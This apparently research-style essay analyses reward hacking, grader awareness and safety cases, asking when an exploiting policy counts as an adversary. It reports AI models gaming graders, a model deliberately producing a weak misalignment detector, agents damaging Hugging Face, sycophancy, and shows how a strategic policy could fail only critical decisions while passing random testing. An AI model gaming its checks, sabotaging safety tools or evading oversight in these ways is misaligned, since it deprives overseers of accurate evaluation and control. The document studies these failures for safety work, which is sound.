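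Suppose the curve either holds for every model or holds only up to some level of capability, beyond which policies work out the reward model's errors and gold reward collapses. Both hypotheses predict the same results for every model below that level, so those results can't favour either one. Someone who gave the second hypothesis a 20% chance, with the break lying beyond any model yet tested, should still give it 20% after a hundred perfect fits, because the fits only rule out a break within the range already tested.

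To learn about a break further along the curve, the developer has to study the mechanism, for example by running the changed-grader test on each new model. The old curve is a reasonable guide to the next model as long as behaviour doesn't follow the description of the grader. Once behaviour starts to follow that description, the curve is no longer a good guide, even if gold reward still fits it.

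The mechanism may be changing. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking grew during o3's training, and a comment on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* reports that "exploitative grader awareness" also increases over training in recent Anthropic models such as Mythos Preview. This evidence weakens the main reason for expecting Gao and colleagues' formula to hold for newer models, though it doesn't show that the formula fails.

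A trend can also break without an adversary. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on tasks for a long time. The model failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations hadn't captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new evaluations. OpenAI attributes the failures to the model's persistence, which gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. So a developer who is sure that a policy has no model of its grader still can't assume that old measurements will apply.

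### How much evidence is enough

If a policy's failures are a statistical effect, the developer mainly needs to know how often they occur among the trained policy's responses. But if the policy chooses when to fail, that rate is much less informative, and the developer needs to limit the worst the policy could do.

Suppose a policy will make 100,000 decisions, of which 10 are critical, and the developer accepts an error rate of 0.1%. If errors occur at random at that rate, the chance of at least one critical error is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. A strategic policy could get all 10 critical decisions wrong and everything else right, and its error rate would be 0.01%, well within the limit.

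Random testing wouldn't reliably catch this policy either. If the developer checks 3,000 random decisions and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. The strategic policy would pass that check about 74% of the time, even if it couldn't distinguish the decisions being checked from the rest.

Developers increasingly present such evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which covers AI systems trained by debating, is mostly an average-case argument. The developer has to show that the trained system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases and that this fraction won't rise too high during deployment. The sketch also requires a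 separate claim that the system can't cause unacceptable outcomes. The example above shows why a low error rate can't establish that claim by itself.

In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, by contrast, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) start from the possibility that an AI system covertly pursues its own goals. They ask how a developer could argue that such scheming is unlikely to lead to a catastrophe.

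The label has its most direct effect in Google DeepMind's plan for safety research, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Shah, Irpan and colleagues sort risks partly by who, if anyone, is an adversary. They call harm that an AI causes without realizing it a mistake, and say that standard safety engineering, such as testing, can drastically reduce the risk. They describe an AI that knowingly acts against the developer's intent as an adversary. Their defences against it include monitoring it and limiting what it can access, as computer security teams do with an untrusted insider.

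However, they use "knowingly" broadly enough to include an "instinctive" bias learned in training. A policy that sounds confident purely out of habit could therefore fall on the adversary's side of their division, although hardly any of the Goodhart taxonomies would put it there.

A worst-case guarantee for the reward model itself may be out of reach. In 2023, FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that someone would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, and a 35% chance that nobody ever would. The estimates are subjective, but they set a fairly low bar for success. FAR.AI would count the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if attackers could permanently trick it into giving them 10% more in every trade.

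Developers can apply the stricter standard to something other than the reward model. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists kinds of argument that a developer might make. Two of these, that a system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe and that the controls around it are strong enough, do not depend on the policy's goals.

OpenAI's 2026 documents mostly follow this approach. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, and calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI's guidelines treat reward hacking partly as a fault in training. They say developers should avoid reinforcing hacks, check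 the training data with both AI agents and people, and tune graders to penalize exploits.

The same guidelines also allow for a policy that knows about its graders. Developers should track how often models recognize that they are being tested, set thresholds for blocking, and prevent automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning. The last precaution is useful whichever label is right, because training against a grader that reads the reasoning could favour innocent-looking reasoning whether or not the policy understood why it scored well.

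According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI wants monitors that catch nearly all misbehaviour of known types, a standard based on frequency. It also wants a second team member to look for flaws in each safety case and write a dissenting report, and it gives every senior reviewer a veto. After a serious incident, researchers should look for the cause by removing parts of the training or resampling the model's behaviour. These experiments might show whether an exploit was a habit or part of a plan, which an error rate can't show.

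By November, OpenAI was using safety cases. It admits in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that during research it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It therefore trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. This is a worst-case test of the containment, and its result doesn't depend on knowing the model's aims. That seems sensible, because evidence about those aims is still weak. Apollo Research has written that nobody has yet shown that any existing interpretability technique is robust enough to support a safety case.

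A classification similar to "adversary" can also affect which models a company's rules cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has released and some internal models where the risk comes from circumventing oversight.

### From exploits to deceit

People can also draw the wrong conclusion from the word "adversarial" itself. One tempting argument goes:

1. The policy found adversarial examples, meaning responses that the reward model badly overrates.
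2. Adversarial examples come from an attacker who is trying to deceive the model.
3. Therefore, the policy is trying to deceive.

The first premise defines adversarial examples by their effect and the second by their origin, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Reaching it would require evidence that the policy gave these responses because it expected them to mislead somebody.

Published examples of the argument in quite this form are hard to find, but headlines come close. The security company Gray Swan measured how often leading models reward hacked across 25 test scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reported these figures as evidence of lying, although the article describes only models that bypass rules and score well without completing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and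 Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* covered the same figures without mentioning lies. Some of the models may have lied, but we can't tell from the rates alone.

Even a policy that deliberately games its graders may not deceive people elsewhere. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. This "Hacker Opus" hacked and cheated on benchmarks but was no worse than the regular model on alignment tasks that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, for example. But the researchers could get it to do things it otherwise refused when they told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible.

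### From a lack of intent to harmlessness

The opposite mistake goes:

1. The policy has no intent to deceive or do harm.
2. A failure is harmful only if somebody intends it.
3. Therefore, the failure is harmless.

The second premise is false here. If response C cites an invented source for a drug dose, a patient who relies on it is in danger regardless of intent.

The attack on Hugging Face is a real example of harm that the system apparently didn't seek. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* reports that OpenAI's model was apparently looking for an answer key there, and METR also says that damaging Hugging Face wasn't the main aim. The agents did have aims, so the case shows only that harm doesn't require intent to harm. The GPT-4o update that flattered its users is closer to a case with no aim.

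This argument is also hard to find in print. The closest is Shah and colleagues' decision to leave AI mistakes out of their plan, but they say only that mistakes are significantly less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment. They reason that ordinary safety practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they concede that this is partly because "severe harm" is a very high bar.

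The comparison with human mistakes is weaker for RLHF because training removes the mistakes that score badly and keeps those that score well. If the developer tests the policy with the same reward model, or with raters who share its blind spots, the tests will tend to miss the mistakes that survived training. Ordinary testing can still work if the policy is not an adversary, but it needs a judge whose errors differ from the reward model's.

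Learning a harmless exploit can also lead a model to harmful behavior. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks after researchers gave it hints on how to do it. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it deliberately produced a weak tool for detecting misalignment, though nobody had trained it to deceive. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when programming.

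Telling the model during training that hacking was allowed greatly reduced the sabotage and deceit, while strict warnings against hacking increased them. Anthropic's explanation is that a model that thinks its exploits are allowed doesn't learn to connect them with wrongdoing. Hacker Opus behaved well on ungraded tasks, so hacking doesn't always lead to wider misbehaviour. But a developer who ignores an exploit because nobody intended it may leave in place the training that produces a policy with bad intentions.
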